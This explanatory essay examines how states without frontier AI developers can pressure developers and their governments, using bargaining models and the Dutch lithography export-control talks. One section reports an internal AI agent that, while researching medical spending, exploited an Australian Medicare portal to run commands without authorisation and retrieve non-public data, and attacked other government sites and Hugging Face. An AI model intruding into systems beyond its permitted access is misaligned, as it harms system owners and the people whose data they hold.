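# How countries without frontier AI developers can influence the risks developers take

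## Countries without frontier developers and the risk they bear

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026, companies in the United States and China train almost all of them. The models' risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that their operators can no longer correct or shut down. These risks cross borders, so every other government faces the problem of how to get companies it can neither license nor tax to test more carefully, wait longer, or leave out a dangerous capability.

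Here, a developer state is a state whose companies train the most capable models. A non-developer state, or outsider, has no such company, however rich or large it is. A middle power is an outsider with enough market, industrial or diplomatic weight to matter in negotiations, though writers disagree about which countries qualify.

### Who builds and who does not

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit attempt to distinguish countries with frontier developers from those without, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They asked whether any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The test does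 not depend on a country's wealth. Earlier writers had reserved the term "middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which Schwab and colleagues thought left out countries that matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

The researchers chose twenty jurisdictions. Five are in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland and the European Union as a whole. Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru represent the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent Africa. The other eight are India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Their choice also reflected regional balance and the languages they could read, so the list is a sample and doesn't include every important jurisdiction without a frontier developer.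 The Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, is included only as part of the EU.

France and Canada are close to counting as developer states. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold of 10^26 operations. One weakness of a fixed threshold is that chips improve every year, so a French company could cross it with a model that still trails the American and Chinese leaders badly. France would then count as a developer state without having gained much influence over frontier development.

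The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. The British government has more means of influence than most outsiders, since DeepMind's staff and offices are within its jurisdiction and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and deals with their developers. But it has no domestic parent company whose board decides what to train and when to release it. Schwab and colleagues place Britain among the middle powers, which seems right when the question is who can stop a training run.

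Counts of published models give a rough sense of the gap between countries. South Korea's science ministry, whose figures appear in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), reported 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The "notable" label comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of important models, including many that are not at the frontier. Eight is a strong result for a country with South Korea's resources, but its models do not match the best American or Chinese systems.

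The wider gap is in computing power, and spending is a fair guide to who will own it. According to Brookings, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, and it hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. The combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, or a twentieth of what the five American companies plan to spend in a single year. Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of roughly 27,500 Nvidia chips, which will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because Nvidia is an American company. Comparisons with China are less reliable. Private AI investment in 2025 was almost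 $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure omits much of the money that the state directs. Some of the American money also pays for data centres in other countries, which gives those countries some control over the machines.

### Why one country's choice puts risk on others

Developers determine much of what a model can do when they train it, and this carries over to every product built on the model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but users can produce it wherever the model is available. The government of a distant country can punish the user but had no part in the decision that made the offence possible.

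The same structure has a sharper consequence for a catastrophe, because the harm falls on everyone while the gains are shared unequally. In an example with invented numbers, there are 61 countries of equal size. One hosts the developer and collects 40% of the gains from AI, and the other sixty collect 1% each. Everything a country has is worth 100 points, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it in every country. Development goes in steps, and each step brings the world 25 points of gains, with 10 going to the developer's country and 0.25 to each of the others. The first step carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each later step carries three times the chance of the one before.

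A country wants the next step as long as its gain is larger than its expected loss, which is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 100 points. The world as a whole benefits only if its gain of 25 points is larger than 61 times that loss.

| Step | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss per country (points) | Outsider goes on? (gain 0.25) | World goes on? (gain 25) | Developer state goes on? (gain 10) |
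|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.7 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.1 | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | 24.3% | 24.3 | No | No | No |

The outsider would stop after one step and the developer state after five. After five steps, the combined chance of catastrophe is close to 12%. Each outsider has gained 1.25 points and the developer state 50, against the same expected loss of almost 12 points, so the developer state can reasonably consider the risk worth taking. In general, the highest chance of catastrophe that a country will accept at a given step is its gain from that step divided by what it stands to lose. Here that is 0.25% for the outsider and 10% for the developer state, a ratio of forty to one, the same as the ratio of their shares in the gains.

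An outsider in the developer's place would also go on to step five, so outsiders prefer to stop earlier because of their position, not because they are wiser or more careful by nature. The best stopping point for the world is one step later than the outsider prefers, because an outsider with a small share of the gains ignores most of the good that a step does elsewhere.

The example leaves out several factors that affect how much risk each party accepts. An outsider may receive more than 1% of the gains, because people everywhere can use a cheap model. If its share rose to 10%, it would accept three steps instead of one. A larger share can therefore make a country willing to accept the risk without reducing the risk. Rivalry can also lead developer states to take more risk. Acting alone, the developer state in the example refuses step six. If it believes that a competitor will take that step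 regardless, it faces the 24.3% chance either way and loses 10 points by holding back. A developer that thinks every chance is a third of the stated figure will also take step six. The company that makes the decision has less at stake than its country, since its shareholders can lose at most the company.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

Catastrophe is hypothetical, but in 2026 a foreign developer's AI caused a minor, well-documented incident in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco), an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was working on a question about public medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare,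 the national health insurance scheme. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament, the agent got in and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI later described the method in an email. Its model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Neither OpenAI's review nor the Australian officials who examined the portal found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

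OpenAI caused most of the delay in disclosing the Medicare breach, though Australia caused some of it. OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing past agent activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff opened it in a daily check about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both learned of the breach on 19 September. A ministerial aide raised the institute's involvement by text message that afternoon. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister,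 made the breach public on 24 September.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and conceded that the response "was not good enough". By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Australian officials could check their own logs once they knew where to look, but until then they depended on a foreign company to tell them, and no rule obliged it to. OpenAI and Anthropic,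 a rival American developer, both acknowledged to the inquiry that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

By late November nothing binding had followed. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Frontier companies would have to report incidents rapidly and let independent experts evaluate their models. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the announcement, pointed out that there was no draft text, no threshold for deciding which companies are covered and no starting date. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.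 Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review recommended that agencies consider criminal law reform, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Even a strong version of this law would apply only to frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia. The agent that entered the portal was an unreleased model working on an internal task, and it came in over the open internet, so it could have done the same if OpenAI had never had an Australian customer. The threat of exclusion from the Australian market works on OpenAI, which plainly wants that market, but it gives Australia no leverage over a developer that does not.

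Australian pressure may have contributed to changes at OpenAI, though it is hard to say how much. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Forty-eight hours is a large improvement on 83 days. But by then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents, and the Hugging Face attack had already brought it heavy scrutiny at home.

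### What outsiders want and what they can use

Australia wanted more from OpenAI than an apology. The company is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, and Australia's security agencies have urged the government to let frontier companies train models in the country so that it gains "access and influence". Governments in this position usually want some mixture of three things: less risk, access to the models, and a say in how developers build them. These aims can conflict, though people often speak of them as one interest.

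Less risk means that a developer changes what it does, for example by delaying a release or submitting to an outside test. Access means that hospitals, companies and ministries can go on using the best systems on tolerable terms. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments a fair share of the benefits is the more pressing half of AI policy. Brookings worries about access, with some reason. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. A government that fears losing access will hesitate to threaten a developer over safety. Having a say means taking part in making the rules. It does not guarantee caution, since a government may use its vote to ask for cheaper models sooner.

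Countries without frontier developers have several different kinds of influence. The Netherlands can withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and countries that supply minerals and chip materials can restrict their export. The Gulf monarchies can attach conditions to their investments and to the data centres they host. Any government whose market developers want to enter can set conditions for entry, although Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU yet places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Groups of states can conclude treaties without the United States and China, vote in the UN General Assembly, or refuse at summits to treat the developers' risk-taking as legitimate. Countries without frontier developers can also ask the developer states to pay them for the risk they already bear.

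## What counts as leverage and when a threat works

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by making one of its options more or less attractive. A penalty for releasing an untested model can do this, and so can a payment for delaying the release. In the example of 61 countries, the developer state's gain exceeded its expected loss by only 1.9 points at the fifth step, so any penalty or payment worth more than that would have stopped it. The margin was 7.3 points at the fourth step and 9.1 at the third. Outsiders therefore need the least leverage at the most dangerous step, because the developer state's own fear of catastrophe already offsets most of its gain. This advantage disappears if the developer state expects a competitor to go ahead anyway, because it then gives up its full gain of 10 points by holding back.

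A country can be important to AI without having leverage over anyone. It is important if its withholding something would hurt others. But they will change their plans only if they expect the country to withhold it and would be hurt more by that than by giving way.

Persuasion changes what decision-makers believe without changing the consequences of their options. In the example, good evidence would have stopped a developer state that underestimated the danger from taking the sixth step. Outsiders with strong technical institutes, such as Britain, can influence developer states this way without threatening anyone. But evidence alone would not bring the developer state below five steps, because it would still get a larger share of the gains.

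Denial means using a lever to slow or block the activity itself, whether or not the other side gives in. A state that stops supplying a material to chip factories may delay a training run even if Washington refuses every demand. A state loses least from a threat when it never has to carry it out, but denial achieves nothing until the state acts and accepts the losses. Governments can use one asset for both purposes, but they have to know which they intend, because a stoppage meant to delay training should last as long as possible, while one meant to win a concession should end as soon as the other side concedes.

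### A company and its government

A company and its government weigh the same threat differently. The company compares the customers and contracts it would lose with the cost of meeting a demand, such as an outside safety test, and it may well pay for the test to keep even a modest market. Its government also considers military advantage, its rivalry with the other developer state and the precedent it would set by yielding. But a government that yields can bind every developer in the country, whereas pressure on one company may only shift the work to a competitor that sells nothing in the outsider's market.

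Some states can pressure foreign companies even when those companies' governments object. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) opens with an example. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which penalise foreign firms that may have no American presence. European governments protested, but the penalties still put pressure on firms because so much of global finance depends on the United States.

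An outsider that wants something from OpenAI or Google is in a weaker position because the company's home government can step in. The US directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 showed that Washington can override a company's dealings with its customers. Washington could also forbid a company to accept an outsider's terms, or impose tariffs on the outsider over a condition the company would have met with little complaint.

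### How dependence gives one state power over another

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how a large state can gain leverage by arranging its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. A column headed *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* calls this his "influence effect". For example, the same shipments might make up 40% of a small country's exports but only 2% of its large neighbour's imports, so stopping them would hurt the small country more.

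Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025) tests Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. It notes that every sovereign state has some of this power, since it controls its borders and can order its firms to stop trading. It finds that countries adjust their trade to build up more of this power when relations worsen and they expect disputes. Economic size is a poor guide to who has it. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Liu and Yang find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their measure concerns threats to disrupt trade, so it probably misses much of the power that Washington draws from finance and defence.

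Hirschman's mechanism works between pairs of countries, whereas Farrell and Newman study networks, such as those that carry payments and data. Their term "weaponized interdependence" means coercing others through a network that those others depend on. They argue that firms tend to choose the intermediaries that others already use, until most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

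A government that hopes to use a domestic supplier as leverage needs a law that lets it command the firm and an agency able to enforce that law. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, has its headquarters near Brussels and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. But the European Union has no counterpart to the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, so it has controlled access to SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions, at American urging. The United States had a similar gap with the internet. It could gather vast amounts of data from its technology companies but lacked the legal means to make them cut other countries off.

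Farrell and Newman expect that only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China will be able to coerce others through hubs, though they think other states might still play a disruptive role. In both of their detailed cases, the United States is the dominant user of the network, so we can learn little from them about whether a small host could turn a hub against a much stronger state.

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain with few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way around it. The AI supply chain has chokepoints, some of them in countries without frontier developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked for them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so four equal suppliers score 2,500 and a single supplier scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scores about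 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the 1,800 at which US authorities call a market highly concentrated. The fast memory that AI chips need, which comes from three firms, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. Gallium production scores almost as high, but the dominant producer is China, which has frontier developers. A high score shows only that there are few suppliers today. Creating another might take a buyer two years or twenty.

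*The Study of International Political Economy*, the opening part of Susan Strange's book *States and Markets*, distinguishes two kinds of power. "Relational power" is the ability to make another state do what it otherwise would not. Strange's example is Germany, which in 1940 made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. "Structural power" is the ability to shape the arrangements within which other states, companies and scientists have to operate. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* lists Strange's four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Leverage as defined here is mostly relational, while the United States has a lot of structural power from all four sources. If a country withholds a component, the United States may therefore respond by targeting its banks or its defence.

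### Two tests for a threat

Whether a threat works depends on two decisions, one by each side. The developer state, or the company under pressure, gives way if

q × H > C

where C is what it loses by complying, H is the harm that the lever would do, and q is the chance, in its own estimate, that the outsider will use the lever after a refusal. In the example of 61 countries, C at the fifth step is 1.9 points. A lever that does 5 points of harm is enough if the developer state puts the chance of its use above 38%. At the fourth step C is 7.3, and even the certainty of losing 5 points would not change the decision.

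This test assumes that the outsider won't use the lever against a developer state that complies. If the state expects the outsider to use it with probability p even after compliance, complying lowers the state's expected loss by only (q − p) × H. For example, a country that restricts exports partly to protect its own industry will have trouble convincing Washington that the restrictions would end if American companies tested their models better.

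The outsider, for its part, will carry out the threat only if

V ≥ K + R

where V is what it gains from lower risk, K is what using the lever costs it, and R is the harm from retaliation. K includes lost exports and R might include tariffs or the loss of access to models. The outsider gets V only if the lever changes what the developer does or slows the work. If there is an even chance of that, the outsider should count only half of V.

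Suppose V is 20, K is 40 and R is 30, in arbitrary units. A state that used the lever would lose 70 to gain 20, so one state will not do it alone. A developer state that can estimate these numbers will put q close to zero, so even a very large H will hardly matter. The clearest evidence of this is in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, for which Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials about the US-Dutch talks on chip-making machines. None of the Americans named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. Former officials may prefer to remember themselves as unafraid, but carrying out the threat would have hurt the Netherlands too, so the test also predicts that it would have had little effect.

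The outsider bears K and R only when it acts. If the developer state gives way first, the outsider gains its 20 without bearing either, so even governments that would not carry out a threat are tempted to make one. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, observed that nations bluff, and that they also make sincere threats and then change their minds. In *The Art of Commitment*, he says the difficulty is making a threat persuasive.

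His remedy was for the weaker party to limit its own options. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet works only if the seller learns of it in time and cannot get the third person to cancel it.

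A government can do something similar by making it more damaging to itself to back down. If backing down would lose it votes or reputation worth B, it will carry out the threat when V + B ≥ K + R. With the numbers above, B has to be at least 50. Schelling mentions public statements that turn opinion against any concession, and laws that the legislature cannot amend before the talks end. A law that closes the market to untested models and does not let ministers grant exceptions would be a commitment of this type.

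The developer state may refuse anyway, and the outsider then loses 70 to gain at most 20. The developer state can also lobby the legislature to change the law, as the seller might approach the holder of the bet, and it can make commitments of its own. Schelling noticed that a party with many other negotiations can refuse a concession more convincingly, because everyone else would ask for the same. The United States has this advantage because it deals with dozens of outsiders at once, while an outsider that wants a safer American model has only one government to bargain with.

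### Sharing the cost of a lever

A group of states may gain from an action that would leave any one of them worse off if it acted alone. If ten states each gain 20 from lower risk and split losses of 70 equally, each loses 7 and comes out 13 ahead. But any one of them would do better by staying out while the other nine act, since it would gain 20 and lose nothing.

| States that share the cost of 70 | Cost to each | Gain to each after costs | Would the group use the lever? |
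|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | −50 | No |
| 3 | 23.3 | −3.3 | No |
| 4 | 17.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 7.8 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 10 | 7 | 13 | Yes |

Four states are the smallest group that can act. In a group of exactly four, nobody gains by leaving, because the other three would give up and each state would lose its 2.5. In a larger group, a member can leave and expect the rest to carry on, until one more departure would end the effort. A small group whose members all know they are indispensable can therefore be more stable than a large one, although each member contributes more.

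Equal sharing is also harder than the table suggests. The state that controls the lever bears most of K, and retaliation will probably fall on it first. The other nine would have to pay it 63 between them to bring its cost down to 7. If the developer state retaliates against every member with the full 30, the total cost is 340 against a total gain of 200, and a group of ten fails too. But the developer state might find it too expensive to punish ten trading partners at once, and would then have reason to offer one or two of them an exemption.

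The Cambridge researcher Siyi Liu is more hopeful about small coalitions in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026). She argues that states with different specialities can combine them into collective bargaining power. Her example is the supply chain for the optical parts of advanced AI chips, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms make different components. A coalition of suppliers can stop a buyer from switching to a supplier in another country. But one of the firms in her example is American, so this group would be of little use against the US government.

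### Three conditions for a middle power

Dylan draws three conditions for a middle power's leverage from the Dutch talks:

1. It must control a chokepoint asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access to the asset must cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power must be able to withstand escalation for as long as the dispute requires. Escalation can be vertical, with more pressure in the same field, or horizontal, with pressure in another field such as finance or security.

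The conditions correspond fairly well to the two tests. An asset that is hard to replace makes H large, and a state that can withstand escalation has a low R. The second condition's comparison of losses is less reliable. Suppose the leading power would lose 30 and the middle power 40, so the middle power fails the condition. If the middle power would lose another 30 to retaliation but values the lower risk at 80, it will still carry out its threat, and a leading power that has to give up only 10 to comply should do so. A country that fears an AI catastrophe enough may therefore have more leverage than its trade figures suggest.

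The conditions also don't guarantee success, because they leave out C, the leading power's loss from complying. A middle power might have an irreplaceable asset, lose little by withholding it and fear no retaliation, and still fail because it asks for too much. If the leading power would lose 50 without the asset and 60 by holding back its best model, it will give up the asset. The same country might succeed with a smaller request, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours. The conditions also come from a single negotiation in which the middle power, in Dylan's judgment, had little leverage. They are a reasonable account of what was missing there, but one failure cannot prove that all three are necessary everywhere.

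### What lets a great power ignore a lever

H depends on how quickly the developer state can replace a banned material, how much it has stockpiled and how long the outsider can keep up the ban. Suppose the developer state loses 10 units for every month it lacks the material. It has six months of stock and needs 24 months to build a replacement supply. A ban lasting the full 24 months does 18 months of harm, or 180 units. If the outsider's own exporters can bear the ban for only nine months, the harm is three months' worth, or 30 units. The developer state can then reduce the harm to nothing by adding three months to its stockpile, at the cost of some warehousing.

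The kind of restriction matters too. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the finished product. If a material accounts for 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by 1%, which no AI developer would notice. An outsider gets leverage from such a material only by cutting off the supply, which is also the step most likely to provoke retaliation.

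A lever can also take effect too late to influence the decision that worries the outsider. A ban on selling chipmaking machines doesn't stop chips that are already installed, so if a company has the hardware for next year's training run, the ban affects only later models. The ban may still be useful as a form of denial, in which case V is the value of delaying those models. But it is a weak threat, because the company can finish the run before the ban harms it.

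Buyers also react to supply restrictions, and sometimes to threats alone, by looking for other sources. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers, as Siyi Liu recounts. Farrell and Newman describe the same reaction in China, where the first US decision to cut the telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Even when Western governments had only talked of excluding Russia from SWIFT, Moscow began to look for payment systems that they could not control.

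The outsider should therefore add the loss of future leverage to K. How fast it loses that leverage depends on the asset. Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than deposits for every mineral with reported reserves. Other countries could build refineries, given money and several years, so an outsider may be able to make serious use of its control over refining only once.

Unlike stocks and substitutes, retaliation reduces q and leaves H unchanged. The developer state may be badly exposed to a cut-off and still ignore the threat because it is confident that the outsider fears the consequences more. That confidence can be mistaken, since retaliation is also a threat and harms the state that carries it out. The former American officials whom Dylan interviewed said they had held back against the Dutch mainly because they valued alliances. An administration that values its allies less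 will have less reason to hold back, so an outsider's leverage can change after an election in Washington even if the outsider's own industry has stayed the same.

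## Dutch control of chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If any country without frontier AI developers has industrial leverage over the US government, the Netherlands should. Between 2022 and 2024, the US government pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. Those talks are the best available evidence of how much control over an essential technology helps a small ally.

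### How a lithography machine works

A chip is made of many thin layers of circuitry on a disc of silicon called a wafer. To make one layer, a factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light. A lithography machine projects light onto the wafer using a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The factory washes off the soft photoresist, cuts the pattern into the surface beneath with a corrosive chemical, strips away the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Generations with smaller numbers are more advanced.

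Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print in one exposure a pattern that takes an immersion machine two to four. Repeated exposures are slow and spoil more chips, but SMIC, China's largest chip maker, has used them to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

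EUV light is very hard to produce. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, striking each one twice and heating it to about 220,000°C so that it gives off light of the right wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. A machine costs between $150 million and $400 million.

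### Why only ASML makes the most advanced type

ASML's monopoly is partly a result of US government decisions. Dylan recounts that Congress cut the Department of Energy's money for EUV research in 1996, and that the American chip maker Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss, a German optics firm, formed their own consortium in 1998, and the two merged a year later. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the Japanese makers of lithography machines. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines and then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

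A competitor would have to repeat research that cost tens of billions of dollars and train engineers in skills they can learn only on the machines. Canon has tried stamping patterns onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out too quickly. China has built a prototype EUV machine that isn't yet commercially viable, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited in an ORF Middle East article on middle powers and chips. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026) summarises a private discussion in which industry leaders and policy experts disagreed about how far behind China is. Some put it a decade behind on EUV, while several put its lag in chip-making equipment as a whole closer to two years.

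ASML assembles the machine, but it depends on American and German firms for parts that nobody else makes:

| What ASML needs | Who supplies it | Country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego | United States |
| Laser that strikes the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Tools that find defects on the wafer | HMI, an ASML subsidiary in San Jose | United States |
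| Licence to make EUV machines | Department of Energy | United States |

The machines also contain chips designed with American software. Germany could stop production just as the Netherlands could, because Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors. The United States could stop it too, and it also has two legal ways to control finished machines that leave Veldhoven. Under its "de minimis" rules, it claims authority over a foreign product when American parts make up more than a set share of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can control goods made abroad with American technology or software.

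### The talks of 2022–2024

China never received an EUV machine. The Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chip makers turned to immersion machines, which became the subject of the later talks.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chip-making equipment and asked its allies to do the same. President Joe Biden discussed immersion machines with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit sales of the machines to China. Japan took part in the same round of talks.

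The Dutch restrictions followed in June 2023 and required a licence to export machines that could align each new pattern with the one below it to within 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models. But in September the government granted ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales from 26% to 45%.

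In October 2023 the United States extended its rules to require an American licence for machines with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres if they contained any American part and were going to advanced Chinese factories. It was now regulating Dutch exports that the Dutch government had chosen to allow. In November Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, about the surge in shipments. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that month, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the most advanced models.

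In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for the remaining models, and the United States withdrew its claim to regulate them. In December 2024 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment, which gave it control over re-exports of ASML machines from third countries.

The delays gave Chinese firms time to buy machines. The American Enterprise Institute, which favours tighter controls, estimates that they bought nearly 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, and that these could print several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips.

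### Dutch leverage or an agreed timetable

Dylan interviewed former officials from both governments. The study codes their answers on whether the Dutch would have restricted exports as early without American pressure, and collects the reasons they gave for Washington's reluctance to use the foreign direct product rule sooner. The published preview doesn't give the number of interviewees, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their answers.

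The interviews supported the view that the Dutch acted under pressure. One former US official said that "the United States was forcing them to". Others said the foreign direct product rule had been available from the start and would have been easy to apply. Some had wanted to protect alliances and worried that foreign firms would respond to the rule by designing American parts out of their products, but none mentioned Dutch retaliation.

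The Dutch arguably still had leverage. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping China manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, called the controls a "down payment" to allies. ASML then made profitable sales for several months before the Dutch rules took effect, and more afterwards. Even the American extension of the controls in October 2023 was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had left it no choice.

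Dylan doubts that these were concessions. The United States would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chip production. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so the gap before the Dutch rules was planned. When the Americans noticed the extra shipments, the Dutch revoked licences.

The Dutch may have used their leverage to bargain for a slow timetable, even though both sides agreed to it. But Washington could have imposed a faster one by itself and chose not to, a decision several of the Americans later regretted. The Dutch probably gained some time for ASML and a less humiliating legal arrangement, but they did not change the outcome. By the end of 2024 they were restricting every machine model that Washington had singled out.

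### A tougher American demand in 2026

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would bar nearly all sales of immersion machines to China. Depending on the version, the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies five to eight months to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States would impose its own rules on their companies.

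ASML could lose a lot of revenue from tighter export controls. China provided a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, though the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. The original bill would also have ended the servicing of machines already in China. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies can also face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

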